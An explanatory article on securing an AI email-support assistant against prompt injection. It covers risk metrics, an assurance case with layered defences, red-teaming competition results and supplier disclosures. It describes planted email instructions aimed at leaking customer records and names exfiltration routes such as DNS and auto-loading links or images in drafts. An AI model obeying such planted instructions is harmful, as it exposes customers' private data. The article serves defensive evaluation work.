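R is the share of all cases in which the system acts wrongly, A is the share in which it acts, and Q is its error rate when it does. A system that never acts has an R of zero even if all its answers would be wrong. Li first noticed this when a classifier met its limit by passing every alert to people. That result did not recur in 20 retrainings, so Li withdrew it as evidence about that classifier. The formula doesn't depend on that result, and the system that acted on a tenth of alerts came close to the same outcome.

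The remedy is to set a minimum for A as well as a maximum for R. If the system must act on at least 80% of alerts and wrongly label at most 5% of all alerts, it must label at least 75% correctly, and at most 6.25% of its labels can be wrong. The support team also needs both limits, because an assistant that never answers an email would never leak a record. The team could, for example, require a usable draft for at least 80% of genuine emails and check this on a sample of old ones.

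### An assurance case for the support assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It contains a claim that someone could prove false, the reasoning for that claim, evidence for each step, a list of known doubts, and conditions that require the team to review the case. Engineers use similar documents, often called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants.

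Suppose the support team adopts both the ban on outside sending and the limit on lookups. Its claim could be: "No text planted in an email can make the assistant give a customer's record to anyone except that customer, our staff and the suppliers that process our data." The exception for suppliers is necessary because the model may run on another company's servers. The argument assumes that the model obeys every planted instruction, and has three steps:

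| Step | Evidence | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The database gives the assistant only the record of the customer who wrote. Code outside the model chooses the record. | An engineer uses the assistant's login to request 50 other customers' records, and the database refuses every time. | An attacker can forge a customer's address, and two customers may share one. |
| The assistant can save drafts but can't send data outside. | An engineer lists the server's outside connections and tries to send test data through each, including DNS. | A draft may contain a link or image that a mail program opens automatically. |
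| An employee sends each reply, and the mail system allows only the address on file. | Staff check 60 drafts that contain another customer's details, mixed in with ordinary ones. | Staff may stop reading drafts carefully when they are busy. |

If one step fails, another may still prevent harm. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the assistant will look up that customer's record, but the reply will go to the real customer. If the limit on lookups has a bug, an employee may still notice the wrong details in the draft. The biggest worry is that the link or image could send data out before anyone reads the draft. The team could address this by having the assistant write only plain text and by switching off automatic loading.

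An attack success rate is a useful check on the whole arrangement. Testers could send 500 hostile emails and count those that led to a record leaving the company. A single success would disprove the claim that planted text *cannot* cause a leak. If none succeeded, the team could be 95% confident that the success rate for such attacks was below about 0.6% per email. At that upper limit, a campaign of 100 emails would still have a 45% chance of causing a leak. The test can therefore reveal a mistake in the design, but support for the claim has to come from the first two steps.

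The third step needs a measured rate, but for people instead of the model. If staff stop 57 of the 60 bad drafts, they miss 5% in the trial, and their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. That is acceptable for a backup but would be a weak basis for the whole claim. The argument doesn't use the rate at which the model obeys planted instructions, because the team has assumed that the model always obeys them.

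The team should review the case when any of these things happens:

- Someone adds a tool, a data source, a network connection or a permission. The engineer repeats the checks on the first two steps before the change goes live.
- The supplier changes the model or its default settings. The team repeats the hostile emails and the staff trial, but the checks on the database and the network still stand.
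- Someone publishes an attack on a similar assistant that uses a route missing from the engineer's list.
- An employee finds another customer's details in a real draft. The team takes the assistant offline until it knows why.
- Six months pass without a review.

A team that relied on the mail filter alone would have to reconsider its whole case after every model update and every new kind of attack.

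### Who should run the tests

The people who built a system know its weak points, and Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences. But builders usually want to launch, and they tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people had an advantage over one program, but the result still suggests that a team shouldn't rely on a scanner alone. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of the defences they are testing.

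A small company can't hire hundreds of testers, but it can test its model with attacks that others have found. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a Gray Swan competition in which participants attacked 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that uses an older or cheaper model should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on the most resistant models.

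Suppliers can test their models more thoroughly than customers can, but they have an interest in good results. Simula's researchers acknowledge that Anthropic disclosed the weaker injection resistance of Mythos 5, but object that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Customers should read the tables as well as the summary. No supplier can test the support team's database rules or mail server, so the team needs someone to check those too. This could be an engineer from another department, as long as they can delay the launch.

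### Can an assurance case become paperwork?

Critics of assurance cases object that teams can write them to justify a decision they have already made, collecting favourable evidence, leaving out awkward results and filing a document that nobody reads again. Such a document can do more harm than having none, since managers may trust it and stop asking questions. Even a document that includes the bad news can leave most readers with the wrong impression, as the quiet disclosure that Simula's researchers criticise shows.

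The format can't make anyone honest, as the objection says, but a team can make the case harder to ignore by linking it to how the team works. The release software could block any update whose tools and permissions differ from those listed in the case, so adding a tool without a review would stop the release. Somebody outside the team could write the list of doubts, and the case could record tests that went badly, as Li's paper does with the result that didn't recur. The case should also be short. The support team's would fit on two pages, and a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours probably doesn't need one.
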